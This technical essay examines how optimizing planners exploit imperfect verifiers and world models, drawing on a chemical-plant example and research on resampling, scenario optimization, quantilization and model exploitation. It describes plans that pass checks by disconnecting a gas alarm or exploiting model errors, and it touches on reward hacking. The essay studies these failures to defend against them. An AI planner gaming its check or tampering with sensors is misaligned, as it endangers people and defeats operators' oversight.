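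*Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images. A fresh verifier judged each answer, and the model received the verdict and explanation before its next attempt. When the first answer was wrong, the verifier had accepted at least one wrong answer by the fifth turn in 76 to 98.5 percent of cases, depending on the model. Repetition alone could explain much of this, since a verifier that accepts 30 percent of wrong answers at random would accept at least one of five in 83 percent of cases. The change in accuracy is better evidence that verdicts can make a model's answers worse. Five of the six models ended less accurate than they started, one by 17.2 percentage points. The paper describes this as a stress test on two datasets and does not claim that accuracy falls in every feedback loop.

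### Resampling against imperfect verifiers

There is more evidence on the simpler method of generating new answers until one passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied it on programming problems, using the original tests of two benchmarks as the verifier and much larger test suites to determine whether programs were correct. Passing programs from weaker models were wrong more often, and more attempts could not change that. Some weak models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, even with unlimited attempts.

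Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for this limit. Let *s* be the probability that a random candidate passes and *a* the probability that it passes and is correct. If the system submits a random passing candidate out of *N*, or nothing when none passes, then

probability of submitting a correct answer = (*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*)

The first factor, the share of passing candidates that are correct, doesn't depend on *N*, which is why the first planner's rate stays constant at one in 99,000. The second factor, the chance that at least one candidate passes, approaches 1 as *N* grows.

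However, Stroebl and colleagues found that the share of false passes rose with the number of attempts, even though the attempts were independent. They explain that models solve easy tasks within a few attempts, so the tasks that need more are mostly hard ones, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong. When they assumed that the harm from a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even with free computation.

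The same thing can happen at the reactor. Suppose that on the few days when the feed arrives damp, only one candidate schedule in 10,000 is safe. A planner that tries until something passes will need about 900 attempts on those days, and the schedule it finds will be unsafe 91 percent of the time. If the operators allow only ten attempts, the planner finds a passing schedule on about 1 percent of damp days and otherwise reports failure. The limit rarely matters on ordinary days, when the first candidate passes 99 percent of the time. The number of attempts doesn't matter when the mix of candidates is known, but a long run of rejections is a sign that the mix is worse than usual.

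Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, measured false passes in mathematics. They grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before the verifier accepted an answer, then had human experts check a sample of the accepted answers. The experts judged 28 percent of the answers wrong when the problem took two attempts, 35 percent when it took three or four, and 49 percent when it took five to eight. A language model that judged the accepted answers found fewer than half as many errors as the experts did in the two-attempt group, and about half as many in the five-to-eight group, so operators who measure false passes with another model may badly underestimate them.

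Earlier work on mathematics fits this explanation. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found a gap between automatically and manually measured accuracy at every sample count, and more false positives on harder benchmarks. *NOVA* (2026) derives a similar result for AI systems that search for new knowledge. As valid discoveries become rarer, invalid results come to dominate what the verifier accepts, even if its error rate is small and constant.

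If a system instead submits the top-scoring candidate, Iyengar's formula says the chance of a correct answer approaches the share of correct answers among the very highest scores, which can be better or worse than the share among all passing answers. In his tests on a set of math problems, choosing by the combined score of many verifiers gave 86 to 93 percent correct answers, compared with about 81 percent when judges only accepted or rejected. On difficult science questions, the same score gave about 43 percent, compared with 46 to 49 percent from a single judge's verdict. The formula applies to any score, including a plan's output. In the counted example, the very highest outputs all belong to unsafe plans, so the share of safe choices falls toward zero.

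Theoretical work also supports this. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) cites a 2025 result by Huang and colleagues that choosing the top-scoring candidate may stop helping as the number of samples grows, if the generator rarely produces good answers. Their remedy was a variant of rejection sampling, which accepts or rejects candidates instead of always taking the top one.

Iyengar also found that a stronger model's wrong programs are more likely to pass a fixed set of tests. Only 1.5 percent of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a small early model, passed the original tests, compared with 31 percent of GPT-4o's. A likely reason is that a strong model's mistakes are subtler. Weaker models still have a higher share of false passes among their *passing* programs, because GPT-4o writes far fewer wrong programs. For plan checking, this means that operators who measured a check's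 error rate as one in 1,000 with a simple planner can't assume the same rate for a better one, even if the better planner has no information about the check. Iyengar recommends measuring the verifier again whenever the generator changes.

The error rates in these experiments are much higher than would be acceptable at a chemical plant, and a program that fails a hidden test is only a rough stand-in for a dangerous plan. But the effect of varying difficulty follows from simple probability, so it should appear wherever a planner keeps trying plans until one passes.

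### The scenario approach

In the counted example, every new candidate is another chance to hit an error. But control theorists have found a class of problems where the optimizer can search an infinite set of decisions without weakening the guarantee.

Suppose the operators choose one number, the coolant flow, and want the lowest flow that would have kept the pressure below 10 bar on each of *N* past days. Each day had its own minimum flow, so they choose the largest of the *N* minimums. This flow fails tomorrow only if tomorrow needs more coolant than any of those days did. If all the days are independent draws from the same distribution, each of the *N* + 1 days is equally likely to need the most coolant, so the probability of failure is at most 1/(*N* + 1).

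Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain convex programs*, extended this to decisions with *d* numbers. The optimizer finds the cheapest decision that satisfies *N* randomly sampled constraints, called scenarios. If the problem is convex, the probability that this decision violates a new constraint is, on average, at most

*d*/(*N* + 1)

Convexity means, roughly, that any mixture of two acceptable decisions is also acceptable, and that its objective value is no higher than the same weighted average of theirs. With ten settings to choose and 999 scenarios, the average probability of a violation is at most 0.01. The operators would need 99,999 scenarios to reduce that bound to the 0.0001 that the reactor's specification allows.

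The proof starts with *N* + 1 scenarios and sets each one aside in turn. The optimizer solves the problem with the other *N*, and the omitted scenario tests the solution. The solution can fail only if adding that scenario would change the optimum. Calafiore and Campi call such a scenario a support constraint and prove that a convex problem with *d* variables has at most *d* of them, so at most *d* of the *N* + 1 tests can fail. The scenarios are random draws, so each is equally likely to be the one set aside, and the average probability of failure is at most *d*/(*N* + 1).

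The proof doesn't use the number of candidates the optimizer compared. It concerns the exact optimum, so it already assumes a perfect search. At most *d* scenarios determine that optimum, however many decisions were available, so more search can't exploit the sample any further. The plans in the counted example have no such structure linking them, and each can be a false pass independently of the others.

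An average can hide unlucky samples. Three years later, Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, bounded the chance of drawing one. The probability that the violation rate exceeds a chosen level ε is at most

Σ C(*N*, *i*) ε^*i* (1 − ε)^(*N* − *i*), summed from *i* = 0 to *d* − 1

where C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* scenarios from *N*. This bound is exact for problems that always have *d* support constraints, so nobody can improve it for convex problems in general. With ten variables, 2,942 scenarios keep the violation rate at or below 1 percent, except for one sample in 100,000. A rate of 0.1 percent takes 29,513 scenarios.

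These guarantees require the problem to be convex and to have a solution, with a fixed rule for breaking ties if there are several. The scenarios must be independent draws from the conditions the decision will later face, although nobody needs to know their probabilities. The planner must also return the optimum. If it can choose any decision that satisfies the sampled scenarios, it might choose one that violates many others, and the bound doesn't cover that case.

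Choosing from a list of separate schedules is not a convex problem, and neither are many problems in chemical engineering. *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) describes an extension of the theory to these cases. The operators first solve the problem, then find the smallest set of scenarios that would have produced the same solution. A larger set gives a weaker guarantee, and the operators can't know its size in advance.

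Conditions can also change after the operators collect their sample. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) tested a different statistical guarantee, which limits violations to 5 percent, for robots that choose among several candidate actions and can decline to act. The median violation rate was 2.7 percent under the original conditions but 8.7 percent when one parameter was well outside the calibrated range. The decision itself can also change the conditions. Zhu and Han (2026), in *Performative Scenario Optimization*, address this by drawing new scenarios after each decision and optimizing again. They prove that this process converges if decisions affect the conditions only weakly.

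Control engineers still use the scenario approach. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) describes its use in controllers that plan ahead, where each scenario is one possible sequence of disturbances. If the operators checking a plan generate 100,000 scenarios with the simulation, the bound limits violations only in the simulation, and none of the scenarios will include the side reaction with water. To cover the simulation's errors, the scenarios must come from measurements at the real plant, including days with damp feed.

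## Extremal and causal effects: plans outside the model's tested range, and plans that change what it describes

Measurements from a real plant only cover the conditions in which engineers took them. A planner can propose feed rates or temperatures that nobody has tried, which can lead to an extremal effect. It can also propose an action that changes what the plant's readings mean, which can lead to a causal effect.

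### Two forms of the extremal effect

Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal effects into two forms. In *model insufficiency*, one law holds everywhere, but the model contains a simplified version that is accurate only in its tested range. In a *change of regime*, a different law applies beyond some point, so a model can be exactly right inside the tested range and still fail outside it.

As an example of model insufficiency, suppose the true harm from a plan is

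*x* + 0.001*x*³

and engineers have only tested plans with *x* between 0 and 10. The cubic term is small there, so they leave it out and use a model that predicts a harm of *x*. The error is 2.5 percent of the prediction at *x* = 5 and 10 percent at *x* = 10. At *x* = 100, the model predicts a harm of 100, but the true harm is 1,100.

For the reactor, *x* could be the percentage by which a schedule raises the feed rate above normal, and the harm could be the resulting rise in peak pressure, in hundredths of a bar. If the normal peak is 8 bar, 10 percent more feed gives a predicted peak of 8.10 bar and a real peak of 8.11, a difference many gauges wouldn't show. Doubling the feed gives a predicted peak of 9 bar, which passes the check, but a real peak of 19 bar. A better fit to the same data hardly helps, because the best straight line through zero for the tested range has a slope of 1.06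 and so predicts a harm of only 106 at *x* = 100.

With very precise gauges, the engineers could find the cubic term without leaving the tested range, but precision doesn't help with a change of regime. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds their design limit. They also mention that the relationship between height and wind speed changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, so someone who has learned it perfectly near the ground will still get it wrong higher up. Similarly, if a different reaction takes over in the reactor at 240 °C, measurements between 150 and 200 °C may contain no trace of it.

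### Why a light search may show no failure

Suppose the planner's candidate schedules raise the feed rate by exponentially distributed amounts averaging 5 percent, so 86 percent of them lie within the tested range. Output rises with the feed rate, and the planner submits the most productive schedule that passes. The table shows the average feed increase in the submitted schedule, the pressures at that increase, and the chance that the real peak exceeds 10 bar.

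| Plans compared | Extra feed | Predicted peak | Real peak | Chance of exceeding 10 bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15% | 8.15 bar | 8.18 bar | 0.03% |
| 100 | 26% | 8.26 bar | 8.43 bar | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 49% | 8.49 bar | 9.66 bar | 23% |
| 1,000,000 | 72% | 8.72 bar | 12.45 bar | nearly 100% |

Operators who compare ten schedules a day could run the plant for years without an accident and conclude that the simulation is good enough. If they then bought faster computers and compared a million, the first schedule they chose would almost certainly exceed the limit. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes extremal effects as especially frightening because weak optimization may show no sign of the breakdown. A change of regime gives even less warning. If the new reaction starts at 240 °C, the simulation could have a perfect record while stronger searches raise the temperature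 from 200 to 235 °C.

More search increases the effect only while it pushes plans further outside the model's tested range. If the pumps can deliver at most 20 percent extra feed, no schedule's real peak exceeds 8.28 bar, even after a search of a million candidates. If the product degrades at high feed rates, so that output is highest at 7 percent extra feed, a stronger search brings the schedule closer to 7 percent, where the simulation is accurate. A planner that takes the first passing schedule exceeds the limit about once in 39,000 schedules, no matter how many candidates it tries before one passes.

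Optimization often pushes plans outside the tested range, and a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell shows one reason why. In this model, which Neth analyzes in *Against Proxy Optimization*, resources are limited and the proxy depends on only some of the features that matter. At the proxy's maximum, every feature it ignores has its lowest possible value. If an ignored feature were any higher, the optimizer could lower it slightly, use the freed resources on a feature the proxy measures, and get a better score. Suppose the plant's operators have always added an expensive inhibitor, a chemical that suppresses a side reaction. A simulation that engineers fitted to data from those days may have no variable for the inhibitor, in which case a planner with a fixed budget would drop it and buy more feed.

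Neth also shows that the result can be harmless. In one example, the true value is the sum of two features and the proxy counts only one of them. Maximizing the proxy reduces the true value from 6 to about 4.25 if both features start at 3, but increases it from 4 to 4.25 if both start at 2. The theorem describes only where the optimization ends, not how much search the planner needs before the harm appears.

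### How extremal effects differ from regressional ones

Garrabrant uses a normal distribution to separate the two effects. Suppose each plan has a score and a true value, both standard normal, with a correlation of 0.8. A plan with a score of 3 is then worth 2.4 on average. This overestimate is the regressional effect, but plans with higher scores are always better on average.

Now suppose that some plans are impossible, and the only feasible ones are those where

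score² + true value² < 9

This condition has little effect on ordinary plans. Plans that score 1 still have an average true value of 0.8, and those that score 2 average about 1.4. But a plan that scores 2.9 can't have a true value above 0.77, and as the score approaches 3, the true value must approach zero. A planner that compares more and more plans will find better ones at first, because score and true value are correlated, and worse ones later, because the condition limits the true value of plans with very high scores.

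When errors are independent of the true value, the chosen plan is on average no worse than a random one, even if the errors are heavy-tailed. Extremal effects can make it worse than a random one. In the feed example, a random schedule has a real peak only slightly above 8 bar, while the best-scoring schedule of a million reaches 12.45 bar.

The repairs for regressional effects don't work well here either. The model's errors within the tested range are at most 0.01 bar, so the Bayesian correction would barely change a predicted peak of 8.72 bar. A second simulation fitted to the same data would probably leave out the cubic term too. A more cautious Bayesian model could allow for unknown terms that matter only at high feed rates. Demski and Garrabrant accept this solution in principle but doubt that anyone can trust a prior to account for the problems with plans that an optimizer has selected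 for scoring well under that same prior.

### Staying inside the tested range

The most direct fix is to reject every plan outside the range where engineers have tested the model. If the operators cap the extra feed at 10 percent, the simulation's error never exceeds 0.01 bar, however hard the planner searches. The cap also reduces output. Schedules with up to 52 percent extra feed are safe in this example, but the operators can't know that from their data.

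They can widen the range gradually by running the plant at 12 percent, measuring the pressure and correcting the simulation before going further. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (Manheim, 2018) recommends this kind of outside check before an optimizer moves far, particularly into areas beyond the existing data. Small steps work well against model insufficiency because the error grows smoothly, but they are riskier near a change of regime, where a single step can cross the threshold.

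Neth discusses a related strategy of optimizing until things start getting worse and then stopping. This requires someone to notice the decline, which is difficult when the harm is delayed or hard to measure. No decline is visible while a planner searches in simulation, because the predicted results keep improving and nobody measures a real pressure until the plant runs the chosen schedule.

The tested range can also be hard to define. A day's schedule contains dozens of settings, and each one can be within its usual limits while the combination is new. The plant may have run hot on some days and with a high feed rate on others, but never both at once.

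Experiments with language models provide some evidence that a limit can be too strict. Developers often train these models to produce answers that a separate reward model rates highly, and the reward model becomes less reliable as the answers move away from its training data. In one set of experiments in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), stricter limits kept the reward model more accurate throughout training, but limits that were too strict could lower the language models' win rate against competing answers.

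### Quantilization

Quantilization limits optimization without anyone having to specify which plans are outside the tested range. Jessica Taylor developed the method, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced in *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer starts from a distribution of plans that people trust, such as the schedules the plant's engineers might write. It ranks these plans by score, keeps the top fraction *f*, and picks one of them at random in proportion to their original probabilities.

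Demski and Garrabrant explain the guarantee. If the model overrates a plan from the trusted distribution by at most *c* on average, it overrates the quantilizer's plan by at most

*c*/*f*

on average. No plan is more than 1/*f* times as likely under the quantilizer as under the trusted distribution, so the average error can't grow by more than that factor. The bound covers the worst case, in which all of the overrating is concentrated in the top fraction. Nobody needs to know which plans the model overrates.

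The same reasoning applies to false passes. If one in 100,000 of the engineers' schedules is a false pass, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1 percent chooses a false pass at most once in 1,000 picks. To meet a requirement of one in 10,000, it would have to pick from the top 10 percent. In the feed example, all the schedules that exceed 10 bar are in the top 1 percent, so the risk rises by the full factor of 100, from 0.0026 percent to 0.26 percent. The quantilizer's average feed increase is 28 percent, while the search over a million plans averages 72 percent but almost always exceeds the limit.

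Capping the number of candidates works in much the same way. If a planner takes the best of 100 random draws from the trusted distribution, no plan is more than 100 times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a single draw. This is the same bound as for a quantilizer with *f* = 1 percent. The quantilizer's advantage is that its bound doesn't depend on how many plans it examines. For example, it can score ten million schedules and pick at random from the best 100,000, and the bound is unchanged.

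Taylor also proved that quantilization is the best strategy among those that limit the expected cost in this way. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) found that this guarantee is useful only if there is a limit to how much the model can *underrate* a plan. Otherwise a few badly underrated plans could cancel out many overrated ones, and the average error would look small even though the top fraction was terrible. This problem doesn't arise with false passes, because a probability can't be negative.

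In Carey's experiments, quantilizers learned from demonstrations of three simulated tasks in which the stated reward was a poor guide to real performance. They did better on all three than systems that fully optimized the stated reward. Compared with simple imitation of the demonstrations, picking from the top 1 percent clearly helped a hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks. One of those was a pinball game, the only task for which the theory offered a guarantee. Carey notes that other researchers had independently rediscovered quantilization as a way to plan in a learned world model, though without much analysis of why it worked.

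Quantilizers depend on the trusted distribution. Demski and Garrabrant ask where it comes from and how anyone would estimate *c*. They also worry that operators could keep lowering *f* to get better performance until the system fails, possibly without warning. MIRI adds that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. Repetition is a problem even for simple daily planning, because a one-in-1,000 risk each day adds up to about 31 percent over a year.

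A trusted distribution may also include outputs that the proxy overrates. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates the effect of optimizing two proxies, starting from the same distribution of outputs with an average true reward of 0.31. The first proxy overrates outputs that are rare and bad. Optimizing it raises the true reward to about 0.67 before it falls to 0.40. The second proxy's largest error is on an output that is already common, and optimizing it lowers the true reward from the start. Staying close to the original distribution gives little protection in that case. If the plant's engineers already run a dangerous schedule once a month and have been lucky so far, a quantilizer may well pick it often.

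Learning the trusted distribution from data creates another problem. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study a related method that penalizes an AI for departing from a trusted policy. They prove that the penalty becomes unreliable for an advanced AI if the trusted policy is a learned prediction of what a trusted person would do. A predictor's data can't fully determine how engineers would act on a day unlike any it covers, so the predictor must assign some probability to schedules they would never write. Cohen and colleagues also found evidence from a fine-tuned language model that the result is plausibly relevant in practice, though they consider current systems too weak to show the exact failure.

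Training an AI to behave like a quantilizer is harder than quantilizing a list of reactor schedules, which is easy to do by drawing, ranking and picking. A comment in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, describes this training as an open problem.

### Causal effects

Suppose the plant has a gas alarm, and gas leaks on one day in 100. The alarm sounds on 99.5 percent of the days with a leak and never on the others. In the plant's logs, about one in 20,000 days with a silent alarm has a leak. A model that learns from these logs will predict very few leaks whenever the alarm is silent. A plan that disconnects the alarm will therefore pass the check, even if the safety specification allows only one leak in 10,000 days. Disconnecting the alarm leaves the real risk at one in 100 and removes the warning when gas leaks.

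This is a causal effect. The silent alarm was good evidence that there was no leak, but silencing the alarm doesn't prevent one. Demski and Garrabrant compare the mistake to carrying an umbrella to make it rain.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three interventions that can break the connection between a goal and a metric. In plan checking, the metric is a reading that the model uses to predict danger.

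Disconnecting the alarm is *metric manipulation*, where an action sets the metric directly without affecting the goal. Their example is a teacher who changes students' grades. The planner doesn't need to intend deception. A later section discusses planners that tamper on purpose.

In an *intermediary intervention*, the action changes something on the path between the goal and the metric. For example, a tube might connect the vessel to its pressure gauge. If a plan closes a valve in the tube while the pressure is low, the gauge will keep showing low pressure even if the pressure in the vessel rises.

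In a *shared cause intervention*, the action changes something that influences both the goal and the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who trains general test-taking skills, which makes scores on one test less useful for predicting scores on another. At the plant, colder cooling water might lower both the pressure in the vessel and the temperature of a nearby pipe, which the model uses to predict the pressure. A plan that makes the water as cold as possible lowers the pressure. But once the water temperature is fixed, the pipe's temperature is much less closely related to the pressure, so choosing between plans by pipe temperature may not help. Such an intervention can therefore be useful at first and useless or harmful if the planner takes it further.

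Garrabrant separates causal effects from the other kinds by checking whether the error disappears when one samples situations that already have a good proxy value instead of acting to produce that value. If an engineer picks days with a silent alarm from the logs, only one in 20,000 has a leak, as the model predicts. The error appears only when someone silences the alarm. The extremal effect in the feed example would remain under sampling, because the model would be just as wrong about a day when the feed rate doubled by accident.

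Choosing a plan from a list leads to an intervention, because the control system then carries the plan out. By contrast, operators would be sampling if they used a purity measurement to choose between batches of feed that had already arrived, since that choice doesn't change any batch. The measurement could still be misleading if the planner added a chemical that improved the reading.

### One plan is enough

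A regressional effect needs several plans to choose from, and an extremal effect usually needs enough search to reach unusual conditions, but a causal effect can occur even when the planner proposes only one plan. If that plan disconnects the alarm, the predicted risk of a leak is too low by a factor of about 200, regardless of how many other plans are compared.

The amount of search still affects how likely the planner is to find such a plan. Once found, the plan has a strong advantage in the check, because every ordinary plan leaves the alarm connected and fails when the model predicts a leak on one day in 100. But the operators can remove this particular risk, however much the planner searches, by giving it no control over the alarm. The danger depends more on which interventions the planner can make than on how many plans it compares.

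Demski and Garrabrant suggest that, roughly speaking, regressional effects appear first as optimization increases, followed by causal, extremal and then adversarial effects. The alarm example is consistent with causal effects appearing early, though a planner with the wrong controls could encounter one before any noticeable regressional effect.

The size of the intervention can also matter. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a regulator who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. A few windmills make little difference, but many in one area can slow the wind enough to invalidate the model. They conclude that a causal effect, unlike a regressional or extremal one, can occur even when the regulator has no uncertainty and understands the relationships correctly, because the regulator's own action changes them.

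Mateusz disputes this in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, arguing that an action can't strictly break a causal diagram. It can only appear to when the diagram has left something out, such as the effect of windmills on the wind. Manheim's own post also describes the causal effect as always a mistake of understanding. This view suits plan checking better, because the checking model has to predict what will happen if the plant carries out a particular plan. A model that leaves out the plan's side effects is wrong about that plan, however well it describes the past.

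A correct causal model would therefore remove the effect, but such models are difficult to get. Engineers could disconnect the alarm for a few hundred days while monitoring for leaks another way, and they would learn that a silent alarm doesn't prevent leaks. Manheim argues that even randomized experiments can't establish causal structure well unless they test every combination of actions. A plant with 20 on-off controls has more than a million combinations. Engineers would need far fewer tests because they know enough chemistry and physics to rule out most connections, but a model trained only on logs doesn't include that knowledge.

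Manheim also expects these mistakes to appear during deployment rather than testing. Test environments are usually simple and well specified, and in existing systems people choose the available actions using their own understanding of cause and effect. The plant's engineers would never list the alarm as something to optimize, but a planner with broad access to the control system has no such list to restrict it.

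### Can impact limits help?

Some researchers have proposed limiting an AI's impact, so that it rejects plans that would change the world too much. Such a limit blocks drastic interventions even when nobody can say what is wrong with them. But Manheim objects that the AI has to predict a plan's impact with the same causal model it used to choose the plan. If the model is wrong about the plan's effects, it will be wrong about the plan's impact too. Someone who kills the birds that eat a crop may expect a small and useful change, because their model omits the pests that the birds also eat. Similarly, the checking model predicts that disconnecting an alarm will change almost nothing.

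The objection applies to limits that the model calculates. A rule that no plan may touch the safety equipment doesn't depend on any prediction. But the rule only covers equipment someone thought to list, and a plan could still keep the alarm silent by changing the ventilation so that leaking gas never reaches the sensor.

One commenter on Manheim's post argued that a well-designed AI would understand the risk of causal mistakes and act conservatively where that risk is high. Manheim doubted that existing research was addressing this, but conceded that an AI might be able to identify areas where it doesn't understand causes and take extra care there. This would help when the model is uncertain about the alarm, but not when it is confidently wrong, as it may be after thousands of days with no alarm and no leak.

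Another suggestion was to penalize plans that change the causal structure of the world, by comparing the structure predicted before and after the plan. The hope is that this comparison would be useful even if both predictions are wrong. If the model correctly represents leaks as triggering the alarm, the comparison can detect that disconnecting the alarm removes this connection. But if the model has the connection backwards, with silence preventing leaks, then silencing the alarm leaves the predicted structure intact and the penalty is zero. Manheim himself was unsure how the measure would work, because causal structure can be arbitrarily complex.

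The remaining suggestions involve people in the check. Engineers could give the AI their own causal model along with the metric, so that it can detect when a plan violates their assumptions. Or the AI could explain how its plan would improve the score. The commenter gave the example of an AI meant to make people happier that plans to raise their scores on an online questionnaire by hacking the server. People can see that this plan won't make anyone happier without understanding how the hack works. An engineer would likewise reject a plan after reading that the predicted risk of a leak falls because the alarm will be off.

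Manheim replied that both ideas require people to understand the domain, and often they don't. He added that even an AI with better causal understanding than people could fail if its other abilities grew faster than that understanding. His objection is weak for a disconnected alarm, stronger for a change in ventilation that takes three pages to explain, and stronger still for plans that act on an ecosystem or an economy, where experts disagree about the causes.

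## Experiments: what longer blind search does to plans made in a learned world model

The examples so far assumed errors of a known size and shape, but a learned world model has whatever errors its training left in it. Researchers can measure how those errors affect a plan by running it once in the model and once in the real environment or a simulator that stands in for it. They look for a failure usually called *model exploitation*, in which a plan or policy optimized against an imperfect model does well in the model and badly in reality.

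### An agent trained inside its own model

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, trained an agent to play a scene from the video game Doom in which monsters shoot fireballs from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. They recorded games played with random moves and trained a neural network to predict how a game continues. They then trained a small controller entirely in games simulated by that network, using an evolutionary algorithm that kept the controllers that survived longest.

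In early runs, the controller found a way to move that stopped the model's monsters from shooting at all in some games. If a fireball began to form, the controller could make it disappear by moving the right way. To make such tricks harder to find, Ha and Schmidhuber raised the network's temperature, a setting that controls how random its predictions are.

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
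|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, 0.1, the controller had a nearly perfect score in the model but did worse in the real game than random moves, which scored 210. This result is limited evidence about search, because at that temperature the model's monsters never shoot, whatever the controller does. Almost any controller would score well in the model, so no search is needed to find the error. The real-game scores also come from finished controllers, so they can't show whether a longer search made real-game performance worse.

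### The cross-entropy method

Tian, Wen and Li tested this in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, using world models that other groups had trained and released. Such a model converts a camera image into a list of numbers and predicts how the numbers change when an agent acts. The planner receives a start image and a goal image. The predicted cost of a plan is the distance from the goal to the state where the model predicts the plan will end.

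Their main planner was the cross-entropy method. It draws 300 action sequences from a normal distribution, runs each one through the world model, and keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost. It then resets the distribution's mean and spread to match those 30 and draws 300 new sequences. After 30 rounds, it returns the mean of the final distribution as its plan. *LeWorldModel* (2026), which introduced one of the tested models, notes that the method may settle on a plan that is better than similar plans but not the best overall.

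The search is blind because it selects sequences only by predicted cost, without using any real outcomes. As with the reactor planner that varies its accepted schedules, an error that helps some sequences into the best 30 will also help many of the next 300, which resemble them.

### More rounds, worse plans

In the Wall task, an agent has to get through a door in a wall to reach a goal. Tian and colleagues ran the planner on 148 such problems with DINO-WM, one of the released models, and carried out the planner's current plan in a simulator after every round. The share of plans that reached the goal peaked after 11 rounds and then fell, while the predicted cost fell throughout.

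| Sequences per round | Rounds | Total sequences | Plans that reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 11 | 3,300 | 56% |
| 300 | 30 | 9,000 | 39% |
| 300 | 60 | 18,000 | 28% |
| 900 | 30 | 27,000 | 45% |

The last row shows why the number of candidates is a weak measure of search strength. Repeated refinement is what hurt performance on Wall, so the planner that compared 27,000 sequences did better than the one that compared 18,000 over twice as many rounds.

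A plan can also fail when the model is perfect. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, gave a planner for a robot arm the real simulator in place of a learned model and let it plan five steps ahead. Success fell from 92 percent when the target was five steps away to 41 percent when it was twenty steps away. The score rewarded getting closer to the target, but a good plan sometimes has to move away from it first. With the learned model, success at twenty steps was 40 percent, so a more accurate model would hardly have helped.

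Tian and colleagues can rule this out as the main cause of the decline on Wall because they also applied the planner's cost formula to the place where each plan actually ended. This true cost rose after round 11 while the predicted cost fell, and only errors in the model can make the two costs differ.

Further tests covered thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. Some used a second planner, MPPI, which takes a weighted average of the candidates. In seven combinations, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 percent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8 percent. With DINO-WM and the cross-entropy method, the figure was 52 percent on Wall and zero on two other tasks, so the risk can depend on the task even with the same planner and kind of model.

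These percentages overstate the net harm because they count every problem that any of the 30 rounds solved. On Cube, where a robot arm moves a block, the final plan failed on 16 percent of these problems, but the success rate fell only from 68 to 64 percent because later rounds also solved new problems. On Wall, however, the net loss was large. In every case where Tian and colleagues could compare a problem's working plan with the later failing one, the failing plan had the lower predicted cost.

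### Where the errors came from

The errors on Wall came from a mismatch in the training data. In the recorded images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but in the position labels stored with the images, it moves one. The model learned from both and predicts only half of the real movement. The failing plans relied on this error and used actions that were too large.

When Tian and colleagues trained the model further on corrected positions, the share of solved problems that the planner later lost fell from 52 to 5 percent, and the final plan's success rate rose from 39 to 82 percent. Further training on the original labels barely helped. The usual test of prediction accuracy gave a normal result, so it would not have revealed the fault.

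A better result on that test doesn't guarantee fewer lost problems either. On TwoRoom, another task with a door between two rooms, a technical adjustment cut the model's average prediction error by about 80 percent, but the share of lost problems rose slightly, from 7 to 10 percent.

### Can the model's own predictions give a bad plan away?

Tian and colleagues looked for a score that separates failing plans from working ones. They measured how often each score ranked a random failing plan as more suspicious than a random working one, so guessing would get 50 percent. The predicted cost got 51 percent on Wall and 55 percent on Cube. The distance between the predicted end state and the training data did no better than guessing. The best score they computed from the predictions got 56 percent on Wall and 63 percent on Cube.

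The planner has already selected plans whose predicted futures look like success, so the predictions contain little that distinguishes one plan from another. This is a problem for plan-checking, because the verifier sees only the predictions.

Two repairs gave the planner information beyond the predicted cost. One used an ensemble of five predictors, the released one and four that Tian and colleagues had retrained, and penalized plans on which the predictors disagreed. This raised success on Wall from 39 to 61 percent. However, predictors that learn from the same wrong labels may well share an error, which a penalty on disagreement would miss.

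The other repair, called a round-trip check, raised success to 76 percent. It uses a small network that infers, from two consecutive states, the total of the five actions between them. The planner applies this network to the model's predicted states and penalizes a plan if the inferred total doesn't match the planned one. In the Wall example, a plan includes a large action but the model predicts a small movement, so the total inferred from that movement doesn't match the plan.

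The round-trip check lowered the share of lost problems on Wall to 10 percent, but the planner still optimizes against the combined score. When the search ran for 60 rounds instead of 30, success with the check fell from 76 to 65 percent on Wall, although it rose slightly on Cube. The check did not significantly help where the planner had rarely lost problems, and in one of those cases success dropped from 67 to 52 percent. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend first carrying out the plans for about 50 problems to see whether a planner needs the check, which is easy in a simulated maze but much less desirable in a chemical plant.

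### Which Goodhart effects are these?

Part of the decline looks regressional. On Wall, on average, 85 percent of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates was real at round 10, compared with 44 percent at round 20. This fraction is the factor *k* in the Bayesian correction for the optimizer's curse. It probably fell because the candidates become more alike with each round, so the real differences between them shrink faster than the differences in error.

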